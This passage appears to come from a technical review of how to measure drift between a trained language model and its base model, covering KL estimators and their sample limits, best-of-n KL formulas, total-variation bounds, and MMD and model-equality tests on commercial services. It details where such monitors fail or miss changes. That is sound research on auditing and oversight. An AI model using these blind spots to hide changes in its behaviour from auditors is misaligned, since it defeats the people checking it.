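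Reducing noise in the gradient also seems to help. Amini and colleagues derived a Rao-Blackwellized version of the correct gradient and trained 18 models with it and 18 with the k1 version, at a range of penalty strengths. They then selected the models for which no other had both a higher reward and a lower KL. Of these, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwellized runs, and the share was 95% among models with a KL below 5 nats.

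## How tight are the bounds and formulas that replace a direct KL measurement?

The estimators in the previous section need the probability of every sampled reply under both models. An outside auditor often lacks one or both. With best-of-n sampling, even the developer lacks π(y), because selection changes how often each reply comes out but produces no new model that could score it. In these cases people use lower bounds computed from samples, a formula for best-of-n, and inequalities that convert a KL figure into a limit on total variation. The lower bounds understate large drift, and the best-of-n formula overstates drift, sometimes severely.

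### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Take any bounded function f that assigns a number to each reply. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is

KL(π‖π0) ≥ E_π[f(y)] − ln E_π0[e^{f(y)}]

Both averages can come from samples, so nobody needs to know a probability. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a short proof. Define a third distribution ρ by multiplying π0(y) by e^{f(y)} and rescaling so that the total is 1. Then

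KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ln ρ(y) − ln π0(y)] + KL(π‖ρ)

The first term on the right is a lower bound on the KL because the second is never negative. The bound equals the KL when ρ is the same as π, which happens when f is the log-ratio ln π(y) − ln π0(y) plus any constant. For the chatbot whose share of therapy replies rose from 10% to 50%, setting f to 1 for therapy replies and 0 for the rest gives a bound of 0.5 − ln(0.9 + 0.1e), or 0.34 nats, compared with a true value of 0.51. In practice, people train a neural network as f to maximize the bound.

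The average of e^f over base samples can be unreliable because replies that never turn up in the sample can dominate the true average. Suppose the base chatbot answers in verse once in e^20 replies (about 485 million), and the trained one always does. The KL is 20 nats. Let f be 20 for verse and 0 otherwise. The true average of e^f under the base model is about 2, half of it from verse, so the bound is 20 − ln 2, or 19.3 nats. A sample of 10,000 base replies will almost certainly contain no verse, so the sampled average is 1 and the estimated bound is 20 nats. If f is raised to 100 for verse, the true bound barely changes, but the estimate rises to 100 nats, five times the actual divergence. A network trained on this sample could keep raising f without limit.

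A cautious analyst must therefore allow for events the sample missed. With N base samples, an event of probability 1/N fails to appear at least a quarter of the time. If f takes its maximum F on such an event, the true average of e^f is at least e^F/N, so a safe reading cannot exceed F − (F − ln N) = ln N.

### Why N samples certify at most ln N nats

McAllester and Stratos prove that this limit applies to every distribution-free lower bound, meaning one that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible pair of models. If someone computes such a bound B on KL(π‖π0) from N base samples, with full knowledge of π's probabilities, then for any π and π0 and any N of at least 2, B exceeds ln N with probability at most 4δ.

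The proof compares the base model with an impostor that is almost the same:

m = (1 − 1/N) π0 + (1/N) π

The impostor m samples from π with probability 1/N and from π0 otherwise. It therefore gives every reply at least 1/N of the probability that π gives it, so the log-ratio ln(π/m) never exceeds ln N. KL(π‖m) is the average of this log-ratio over replies from π, so KL(π‖m) ≤ ln N.

Each of N independent samples from m comes from π with probability 1/N and from π0 otherwise. All N come from π0 with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4. So if B exceeds ln N with probability p on N samples from π0, it does so with probability at least p/4 on N samples from m. For m, any value above ln N is an error, and the guarantee allows errors with probability at most δ. Hence p/4 ≤ δ, so p ≤ 4δ.

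Ten thousand samples can therefore certify at most 9.2 nats. Certifying 50 nats would take about 5 × 10^21 samples, and certifying the 100 nats that Bai and colleagues' chatbots approached would take more than 10^43. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem for the harder case in which both distributions are available only as samples.

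This limit matters more for measuring drift than for detecting it. A certified 9 nats is already a very large change and gives an auditor good reason to raise an alarm. But a certified curve has to flatten out at ln N, and from then on the auditor can't tell from it whether the model has stopped drifting or has gone from 10 nats to 100.

Samples are even less useful for showing that drift is small. Suppose the optimized chatbot recommends therapy in half of its replies, and none of 10,000 base replies does. With 95% confidence, the base probability of such a reply is below 0.0003, so the KL is at least 3.4 nats. The KL is 6.2 nats if the base probability is one in a million and 13.1 nats if it is one in a trillion. In both cases, 10,000 base replies would almost always include no therapy recommendation, so the sample can't set a finite upper limit on the KL. *Estimation of KL Divergence*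 (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) uses a two-outcome example of this kind to prove that no estimator can guarantee a finite worst-case squared error, whatever the number of samples.

### Ways round the limit

The theorem applies when an analyst can only sample from the base model and assumes nothing about it. A developer with probabilities from both models can average the log-ratio directly. The error then depends on how much the log-ratio varies between replies, not on the exponential of the divergence. This is why Amini and colleagues needed so few samples to measure a divergence of 6.76 nats for their film-review model.

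An auditor with an open-weight base model is also better off than the theorem suggests, because the equation used to prove the Donsker–Varadhan bound holds for any distribution in place of ρ. The auditor can train a language model q on some of the service's replies and use others to estimate

KL(π‖π0) ≥ E_π[ln q(y) − ln π0(y)]

The bound falls short of the true KL by KL(π‖q), so a poor imitation of the service weakens the bound without making it false. If the log-ratio always lies between −1,000 and 1,000 nats and averages 100 over 10,000 fresh replies, then the KL is at least 75 nats with 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the likely error of an average of bounded numbers. That is eight times the bound that could be certified from the same number of base samples without π0's probabilities.

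An auditor with only samples can instead fit a second model, q0, to the base replies and use ln q(y) − ln q0(y). McAllester and Stratos recommend this approach, which estimates the divergence as a difference of two cross-entropies (the average negative log-probabilities that the fitted models give to the samples). The error in each cross-entropy estimate shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, but their difference is no longer an upper or lower bound on the divergence. If q0 gives too little probability to rare base replies, the result is too high.

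Assumptions about the distributions can also help. Bu and colleagues assume that there are k possible outcomes and that none is more than f times as probable as under the base model. The number of base samples then has to be large compared with kf/ln k. If an auditor sorts replies into 100 categories and assumes a ratio of at most 50, that quantity is about 1,100, so the task is manageable. However, a KL computed on categories misses changes within a category. For whole replies, k is around 10^530, so far too many samples would be needed even with this assumption.

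### Estimators without a guarantee

Many estimators approximate the KL divergence without guaranteeing a bound on it. Researchers have mostly tested them on mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the distribution of matched pairs, such as sentences and their translations, from the distribution of randomly shuffled pairs, so the results carry over to other KL divergences.

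One group of estimators trains a network, like a classifier, to tell π's outputs from π0's, and the network's score for an output approximates the log-ratio. This group includes the Donsker–Varadhan bound with a trained f and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ) bound, E_π[f] − E_π0[e^{f−1}], which avoids the logarithm. Both bounds need the average over base samples, because without it training could increase f without limit.

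Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show how noisy that average is even when the network has learned the exact ratio π/π0. The variance of the ratio over base samples is

E_π0[(π/π0)²] − 1 = E_π[π/π0] − 1 ≥ e^{KL(π‖π0)} − 1

The last step holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. With N base samples, the variance of the NWJ estimate is therefore at least (e^KL − 1)/N. For 10,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least 0.29 nats when the KL is 6.76, which is tolerable, but at least 220 nats when the KL is 20. In the verse example, almost every sample would put the estimate one nat too high, and a rare one would put it tens of thousands of nats too low.

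Contrastive estimators train a network to pick the true match from a batch. Their estimates have lower variance but can't exceed the log of the batch size. Song and Ermon instead reduce variance by clipping extreme ratios before averaging them, but this can add bias, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

McAllester and Stratos compared the estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, where the true value is known. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs and tuned its settings to bring its estimates as close as possible to the true value, which no real monitor could do. The estimates are in nats.

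| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| Contrastive | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of cross-entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

The contrastive estimate stops at ln 128, or 4.85. The first two estimates go higher, which doesn't contradict the theorem because they aren't guaranteed bounds. McAllester and Stratos describe both as highly unstable at large values. They also found a mistake in an earlier paper's claim that a moderate number of samples is enough for a trained Donsker–Varadhan estimator. The difference of cross-entropies did best, but on Gaussian data, which are much easier to model than text.

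On real text, the same method estimated 120 bits (83 nats) for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, whose true value is zero. An error of 2.4 bits hardly matters next to 120, but it would hide early drift. In Song and Ermon's tests on images, estimators that model each distribution separately likewise did badly when the true value was small, while classifier-based ones did badly when it was large. Given two independent image pairs, which hold twice as much information as one, the classifier-based estimators often gave nearly the same reading as for one. *On the Effectiveness of Hybrid Mutual Information Estimation* (2023) combines the two kinds, which reduces the variance of the classifier-based part. For drift, this would mean measuring most of the divergence with a fitted model q and using the classifier only for the remainder, KL(π‖q).

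Nearest-neighbour estimators need no training. They work on continuous vectors, such as embeddings, and compare how crowded the two samples are around each point. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, analyse the standard version. For each of N vectors from π, let ε_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other vectors from π, and ν_i the distance to its k-th nearest among M vectors from π0. In d dimensions, the estimate is

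(d/N) Σ_i ln(ν_i/ε_i) + ln[M/(N − 1)]

If the base vectors are sparse around a point, ν_i is large there and the estimate rises. The factor d makes the estimate very sensitive to distances in high dimensions. With d = 100, a 1% error in every distance ratio changes the estimate by one nat, and base neighbours twice as far away as π's own add 69 nats.

For smooth, Gaussian-like distributions, Zhao and Lai's upper bound on the bias of the nearest-neighbour KL estimator shrinks roughly as N^(−2/(d+2)), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many samples in 2 dimensions and about 2 × 10^15 times as many in 100 dimensions. Zhao and Lai also prove that no other method can do much better under the same assumptions, so a nearest-neighbour KL estimate on raw embeddings is not a trustworthy figure in nats.

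### The best-of-n formula

For best-of-n sampling, many papers skip estimation and report the KL from the base model as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation starts by ranking the base model's outputs by reward. Let u be the share of base outputs that score no higher than a given output y. If there are no ties and no single output has a noticeable probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for outputs of the base model. The highest of n such numbers falls below u with probability u^n, so its density is n u^(n−1). Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each output by n u^(n−1), a factor that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. For n = 1,000, an output at the 99.9th percentile becomes 368 times as probable, and a median one all but disappears. The KL is the average log of this factor over the selected outputs:

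∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln[n u^(n−1)] du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last integral equals −1/n. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats, about one nat less than the 6.9 nats (ln n) for a model restricted to the top thousandth of outputs.

The best-of-n KL formula doesn't depend on the base model or the reward, which makes it convenient but also suspect. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound on the true KL. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) credits a second group with the same result.

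The formula overstates the divergence because real outputs are discrete. An output with base probability 0.3 occupies a stretch of length 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. The formula treats the top of that stretch as more favoured than the bottom and counts the difference as divergence, even though the whole stretch is the same output. Beirami and colleagues show that the excess is at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two base samples are identical, and therefore at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ here is the probability of the most likely output. If no reply has a probability above 10^−12, the excess at n = 1,000 is below 0.000002 nats. So the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is small, which is typical of long, varied replies.

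When n²δ is large, the formula can exceed the true KL by any amount. For example, if a base model has two equally likely outputs with different rewards, best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−n). Its KL from the base model can never exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), the KL of a model that always gives the better output, but the formula keeps rising with n. The table shows the true KL at n = 1,000 for several cases in which the formula gives 5.91.

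| Base model and reward | True KL at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Long replies, none with probability above 10^−12, no ties | 5.91 |
| Two equally likely outputs | 0.69 |
| Five outputs, the best with probability 0.0001, the others equally likely | 1.82 |
| Long replies, pass-or-fail reward, 10% pass, ties broken at random | 2.30 |

In the third case, the KL stays near ln 4, or 1.4 nats, until n is large enough to find the rare best output, and then climbs towards 9.2. The formula rises smoothly throughout. Beirami and colleagues' limit on the excess does not cover the last case, because they assume that no two outputs have the same reward. The last case is also realistic, because many training tasks score a reply by whether it passes a program's check. Selection can then at most restrict the model to passing replies, which gives a KL of ln 10 nats here, however long and varied the replies are.

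### Better estimates for best-of-n

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses one extra number, the base model's probability ε for the reply that was selected:

(1 − ε)^n [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] ln{[1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε}

The expression treats the selected reply as the best one possible. If each sample has probability ε of being that reply, the chance of finding it among n samples is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The second half of the expression is that reply's exact contribution to the KL, and the first half applies the smooth formula to everything that scores lower. If ε is tiny, the second half is negligible and the result is close to ln n − (n − 1)/n. For the model with two equally likely outputs, ε is 0.5 and the result at n = 1,000 is 0.69, which is correct.

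The estimate always lies between zero and the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is still an upper bound on the true KL. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random simulations support it. Noise is usually a minor problem. At n = 1,000, a single estimate lies between 0 and 5.9 nats, so its standard deviation is at most 3 nats, and an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error below 0.1 nats.

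Tests of the new estimate on a few prompts used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open model from Google, with either the model's own log-probability or the shortness of the reply as the reward. For "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was already loose at n of about 20, while the new estimate stayed close to a tighter upper bound. A developer whose prompts include both short factual questions and essay requests can therefore expect the old formula to be wrong for some prompts and right for others.

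This estimator doesn't solve the problem of ties. With a pass-or-fail reward and long replies, ε is tiny for every reply, so the estimate is again 5.9 instead of 2.3. A result by Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, covers this case. They study soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates at random with weights λ_i proportional to e^{βr_i}, where r_i is the reward and β sets how strongly high rewards are favoured. Their estimate is

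Σ_i λ_i ln(nλ_i)

which is zero when all the weights are equal and ln n when one candidate has all the weight. It needs only the rewards. They prove that its average over many sets of candidates is an upper bound on the KL of soft best-of-n from the base model.

As β grows, soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n with ties broken at random, and the estimate approaches the log of n divided by the number of candidates that share the top reward. If 100 of 1,000 candidates pass the check, this gives the correct value of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If there are no ties, it gives ln n, which is about one nat above the old formula, so the estimate is more useful when many candidates tie and the old formula is better when none do.

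Phan and colleagues also limit how loose the bound can be for soft best-of-n itself. Its average exceeds the KL the method would reach with unlimited candidates by less than ln 2, and a computer search suggests that the largest actual excess is about 0.15 nats. An earlier bound, from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), depends only on n, β and the range of the rewards. In an example with eight possible outputs, this earlier bound approaches 12 nats as n grows, whether the high rewards go to common outputs or rare ones, although the true KL differs greatly between the two cases.

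If the developer can change the selection method, they can use one whose KL has an exact formula, which is to draw replies until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. This restricts the base model to passing replies, so the KL is minus the log of the probability of passing. Beirami and colleagues give an unbiased estimate that needs only j, the number of failed draws before the first success. The estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, or zero if the first draw succeeds. But the expected number of draws is e^KL, so a KL of 50 nats would take about 5 × 10^21 draws per reply.

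A system can also select several times within one reply by drawing n continuations of a few tokens each, keeping the best and continuing from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL is then at most the formula's value times the expected number of blocks. With n = 4 and ten blocks, the upper bound is 6.4 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among four whole replies.

The old formula overstates how far best-of-n is from the base model. On its own, this is the safer kind of error because it can cause a false alarm but not false reassurance. Beirami and colleagues add that published curves of reward against KL that rely on the formula make best-of-n look worse than it is. The error becomes dangerous when someone applies a threshold set with one method to another. For example, if quality began to fall at a formula value of 6 nats, when the true KL was 2, a limit of 6 nats on a directly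 measured KL would allow far too much drift.

### From KL to total variation

People often want to turn a KL reading into a statement about behaviour, such as "no kind of reply has become more than 5 percentage points more common". That statement limits total variation, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by √(KL/2). The inequality guarantees a limit of 5 points only if the sequence-level KL is at most 0.005 nats, and a limit of 1 point only if it is at most 0.0002 nats. Both values are far below the several nats that are common after training.

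Pinsker's inequality becomes useless as the KL grows. At 2 nats it limits total variation to 1, which is true of any two distributions. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces it there:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

This limit stays below 1 for any finite KL. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to a KL of 1.594 nats and looser above that. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists a third version, 1 − ½e^(−KL), which is simpler and slightly weaker.

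| Case | KL in nats | True total variation | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy replies rise from 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Therapy replies rise from 10% to 100% | 2.30 | 0.90 | no limit | 0.95 |

Amini and colleagues' film-review model has a KL of 6.76 nats from its base model. At that value, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees only that total variation is at most 0.999. No bound that uses KL alone could be much lower, because conditioning the base model on an event of probability 0.00116 gives the same KL and a total variation of 0.9988.

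Applying Pinsker's inequality to the per-token KL can understate how much whole replies have changed. At 0.05 nats per token, the inequality limits the average change in the next-token distribution to 0.16 in total variation distance. But over 200 tokens the KL adds up to 10 nats, and the distribution of whole replies may have changed almost completely.

A large KL doesn't prove that most replies have changed. Suppose a chatbot gives one fixed new reply 10% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. If the base model gave that reply a probability of e^(−71), which is not unusual for a text of 200 tokens, the KL is about 6.8 nats but the total variation is only 0.10. A change in nearly all replies could also produce a KL near 7 nats.

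## Does maximum mean discrepancy still detect differences in high dimensions?

Estimating maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires only samples from the two models, and the error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, whether the samples are vectors of 10 numbers or 10,000. Reddi and colleagues show that this rate does not make MMD equally good at detecting differences in every dimension, contrary to what they describe as a widespread belief. A test has to distinguish the true MMD from zero, and in high dimensions the true MMD can be so close to zero that even a small error can hide it.

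### Why the true MMD shrinks

A fair comparison between dimensions needs a rule for what counts as the same difference. Reddi and colleagues hold the KL divergence constant, because KL limits how well any test can perform. Suppose the base model's outputs are vectors of d independent numbers, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and drift raises the mean of one of these numbers by 1. The KL divergence is then 0.5 nats for every d. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), the true value is

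MMD² = 2 (1 + 4/γ²)^(−d/2) [1 − exp(−1/(γ² + 4))]

With the usual bandwidth, γ² is about 2d here. For the same KL, MMD² then falls from 0.033 at d = 10 to 0.00037 at d = 1,000, a factor of about 90.

The distances between vectors explain the drop. At d = 1,000, the squared distance averages 2,000 between two base vectors and 2,001 between a base vector and a drifted one. Nearly all of that distance comes from the 999 unchanged coordinates.

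The noise, meaning the standard deviation of the unbiased MMD² estimate when nothing has changed, also falls with dimension, but more slowly. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) derives a formula for it. The table applies the formula to 100 vectors from each model, with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Dimension | True MMD² | Noise | Approximate power |
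|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.0032 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.00033 | 30% |

To keep the power constant in this example, the number of samples has to grow roughly as the square root of the dimension, because we don't know in advance which coordinate differs. If we did, we could test that coordinate alone and would need only about 17 vectors from each model for 90% power, whatever the dimension.

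Reddi and colleagues also found that power fell as dimension increased, in simulations with normal distributions that differed in mean or in variance. This happened at every bandwidth they tried, and using the unbiased estimate instead of the biased one made no visible difference.

### Choosing the bandwidth

If the bandwidth γ stays small while the dimension grows, every output counts as completely unlike every other. With γ² = 2 at d = 1,000, the true MMD² in the example is about 10^−239, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any sample.

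Most people use the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth γ to the median distance between pairs of outputs. In the example, this makes γ² about 2d, the value used above. Reddi and colleagues show that a bandwidth of this order makes the true MMD about as large as it can be for this kind of difference, though the MMD still shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

A wider kernel lowers the MMD further without reducing the test's power. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) proves that the power to detect a shift in the mean is the same for any bandwidth γ of order √d or larger. At d = 1,000, raising γ² from 2,000 to 200,000 reduces the true MMD² from 0.00037 to 0.00001, but the noise falls by the same factor. An MMD estimate therefore can't be interpreted without its noise level.

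Very wide kernels also compare little besides the means, because they are almost linear in squared distance over the distances that occur in the data. Yan and Zhang show that a narrower Gaussian kernel has more power to detect differences in the correlations between coordinates, as long as γ² stays proportional to the dimension. In their simulations with 800 coordinates, the narrowest of the four bandwidths they tried, with γ² equal to half the dimension, did best. Since a monitor has to be set up before anyone knows what kind of drift will occur, no single bandwidth is a safe choice.

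The median heuristic can also fail badly. Reddi and colleagues give an example with a kernel that sums the absolute differences between coordinates. This sum typically grows in proportion to d, but they set the bandwidth from the median straight-line distance, which grows only as √d. The true MMD² then falls exponentially with dimension. Using the median of the summed differences would have avoided the problem here.

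### Differences in means come first

At d = 1,000, most squared distances in the example lie within about 5% of 2,000, so most kernel values lie between 0.35 and 0.39. Any smooth kernel is nearly linear over such a short range, so MMD in high dimensions responds mainly to differences in the mean and in the total variance (the sum of the variances of all coordinates). Detecting other differences depends on the kernel's slight curvature and takes many more samples.

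Yan and Zhang let the dimension d and the total number of samples N grow together, with γ² proportional to d, and find which differences the test can detect at each rate of growth.

| If N grows more slowly than | MMD mainly detects differences in | The limit at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| d^(1/2) | means and total variance | 32 |
| d^(3/2) | means, variances and covariances | 32,000 |
| d^(7/2) | the first four moments | 3 × 10^10 |

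The last column gives only a rough scale, because the theorem concerns rates of growth and a large enough difference can show up sooner. The theorem also assumes that no single direction carries a large share of the total variance. Vectors with strongly correlated coordinates behave as if they had fewer dimensions.

One of Yan and Zhang's examples shows that an MMD test can miss a difference between two models even when the KL divergence is large. Both models produce 800 normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers are independent in one model, while neighbouring numbers in the other have a correlation of 0.7. The KL divergence of the correlated model from the independent one is about 269 nats. By Yan and Zhang's formula, an MMD test with 100 samples from each model would detect this difference only about 25% of the time, and it would need about 300 samples from each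 to reach 90%.

The other example compares vectors of 50 normally distributed numbers with vectors of 50 Poisson counts, all with mean 1 and variance 1. A single vector is enough to tell the two apart, because Poisson counts are whole numbers, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the two distributions have identical means and covariances, and with sample sizes well below 50^(3/2), or about 350, the MMD test detected the difference hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm.

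*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) describes a similar result by Zhu and Shao for dimensions far larger than the sample size. In that setting, MMD tests fail if each coordinate has the same distribution in both models, even when the coordinates combine differently. In moderately high dimensions, however, Gao and Shao show that their version of the test can detect differences in means, variances, covariances and higher-order features with power approaching 100%. Their test also does not require recomputing MMD on many random splits of the data.

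### When extra dimensions help

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether MMD loses power in high dimensions, and Reddi and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the experimenters made the two distributions differ. Some shifted the mean of a single coordinate and found that power fell quickly as the dimension grew. Others shifted the mean of every coordinate, so the total difference grew with the dimension, and found that power hardly fell.

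Ramdas and colleagues give a power formula that covers both cases. It applies to a fast version of the test, which compares each output with only two others instead of with all of them. For n samples from each model, a shift of length ‖δ‖ and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, the power is

Φ( √n ‖δ‖² / √(8d + 8‖δ‖²) − 1.645 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table uses 1,000 samples from each model.

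| Dimension | One coordinate moves by 1 | Every coordinate moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | KL 0.5 nats, power 96% | KL 0.05 nats, power 10% |
| 1,000 | KL 0.5 nats, power 10% | KL 5 nats, power 97% |

Training that changes a chatbot's general style could shift many features slightly at once, as in the right-hand column. Training that only makes the chatbot recommend therapy more often is closer to the left-hand column, and adding features unrelated to therapy makes the change harder to find.

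The fast version is a poor choice when samples are more limited than computing time. In the bottom left cell, comparing all pairs would raise the power from 10% to nearly 100% with the same outputs. This takes about two million kernel evaluations instead of 2,000, which is still little computation compared with generating the outputs.

### Learned and combined kernels

A learned kernel helps when the analyst doesn't know in advance how the two distributions differ. The analyst trains the kernel on part of each sample to make MMD as large as possible relative to its noise, then runs the test on the rest. The test needs separate data because a flexible kernel can always be fitted to some accidental difference in its training data.

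Learning the kernel can lower the test's power when samples are few. In the earlier example of a single shifted coordinate at d = 1,000, an analyst with 100 vectors from each model might use half of them to estimate the direction in which the mean has moved, then compare the other half along that direction. Random error in the 999 unchanged coordinates dominates the estimate, and the power is about 19%, compared with 30% for an ordinary Gaussian kernel on all the data. Learning helps when training data is plentiful, for instance from earlier versions of the model that drifted in the same way. If the kernel had been trained on the right direction beforehand, the test would need only the 17 or so fresh samples from each model.

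More training data doesn't always help either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish four language models from quantized copies, which store the weights with fewer bits. Like a learned kernel, a classifier learns which features separate two samples. They used 10,000 training texts from each version and four text encoders. For every pair, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, and guessing gives 50%. With 2,000 validation texts per pair, even the best result could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues report that the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% when the texts came from different models.

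Another remedy is to run several kernels, for example with narrow and wide bandwidths, and raise an alarm if any of them detects a difference. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so every test needs a stricter threshold. With ten kernels and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the simplest correction sets each kernel's rate at 0.5%. In the example with 100 vectors from each model at d = 1,000, this lowers the power of a single kernel from about 30% to about 8%. Setting a threshold directly for the largest of the ten readings usually loses less power, because readings from similar kernels tend to be correlated.

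### Kernels on raw text

A monitor for language models can also compare texts directly, without converting them to vectors. *Model Equality Testing* compares several string kernels. The simplest is 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. With enough samples it would detect any difference, but a small sample of long completions contains no duplicates, so it detects no difference. Another kernel counts all the substrings that two completions share. It can also detect any difference in principle, but it is slow to compute.

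The Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two completions have the same token, worked best. It compares completions only if they answer the same prompt. However, it detects only changes in how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model answers a safety question with "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, dangerous" the other half. If it switches to "Yes, dangerous" and "No, safe" equally often, the token frequencies at every position stay the same, so the MMD is zero.

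The main experiment used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages as prompts. Each model continued them for up to 50 tokens, an average of ten times per prompt. The experiment compared full-precision models with quantized copies and with watermarked ones, in which the provider slightly biases the choice of words to make its text recognisable. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, median power was 77.4%, but it varied by model, as the table shows.

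| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermarked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The maximum mean discrepancy test with a Hamming kernel flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B 6% of the time, the same rate at which it raised false alarms on the unaltered model. It also did badly on 16-bit copies. Other tests could detect those with enough samples, but this test's power rose only slowly as the sample grew, so the kernel seems to miss whatever changes in those copies.

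The choice of kernel mattered more as completions grew longer. When the researchers increased the length from 1 to 50 tokens with the number of samples fixed, the tests based on identical completions lost most of their power after about five tokens. The Hamming and substring kernels lost much less. A kernel based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, detected the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B only 16% of the time, against 79% for the Hamming kernel. This looks like a bandwidth problem, because the kernel was exp(−distance), which is practically zero for two completions that differ in 40 tokens.

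Another experiment comes closer to monitoring drift during training. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B further on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate and tested each checkpoint. After 42 training steps, the Hamming test already detected the change more than half the time. It did so even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts, so a monitor doesn't always need prompts that resemble the training data.

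### Differences that have nothing to do with the weights

*Model Equality Testing* also applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta released. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A service that an MMD test flags may still be running the right weights. Cai and colleagues warn that the MMD between two deployments of the same model can be quite large, even for a reputable provider, and name Together.ai as an example. Their evidence for this example is weak, because they cite *Model Equality Testing*, where Together.ai passed every test. (One of that paper's three authors co-founded the company.) But the general concern is sound, because when Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random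 sampling switched off, the outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how strongly hidden instructions affect such tests. It tested five small open models with unchanged weights, adding one of three system prompts (text that the provider places before the user's request). The prompts were a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The Hamming test detected a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five in which the prompt was a single space.

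Wang and colleagues count these as false positives because the model is the same. For a drift monitor, they are correct detections of a change in the outputs, but the cause is unrelated to training. A developer can rule out this cause by using the same prompts, settings and software for both models, but an outside auditor usually can't.

### A kernel on tool choices

Wang and colleagues propose comparing only which tool a model chooses. Their test, AgentProv, gives the model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do the job equally well. Models have stable preferences among such tools. The test uses 20 situations, each typically with four to six possible outcomes, and samples 50 responses per situation. It shuffles the tools and gives them descriptions of similar length, so that neither order nor description length determines the choice. The kernel is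 1 if two responses come from the same situation and choose the same tool, and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the squared distance between two lists of about 100 frequencies.

This kernel also counts only exact matches, but with so few possible outcomes, matches are common. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarm when it compared a model with itself. The Hamming test did equally well on these pairs. In the experiment with system prompts, AgentProv did better than MMD on text embeddings, reporting a difference in 1 of 15 cases rather than 3.

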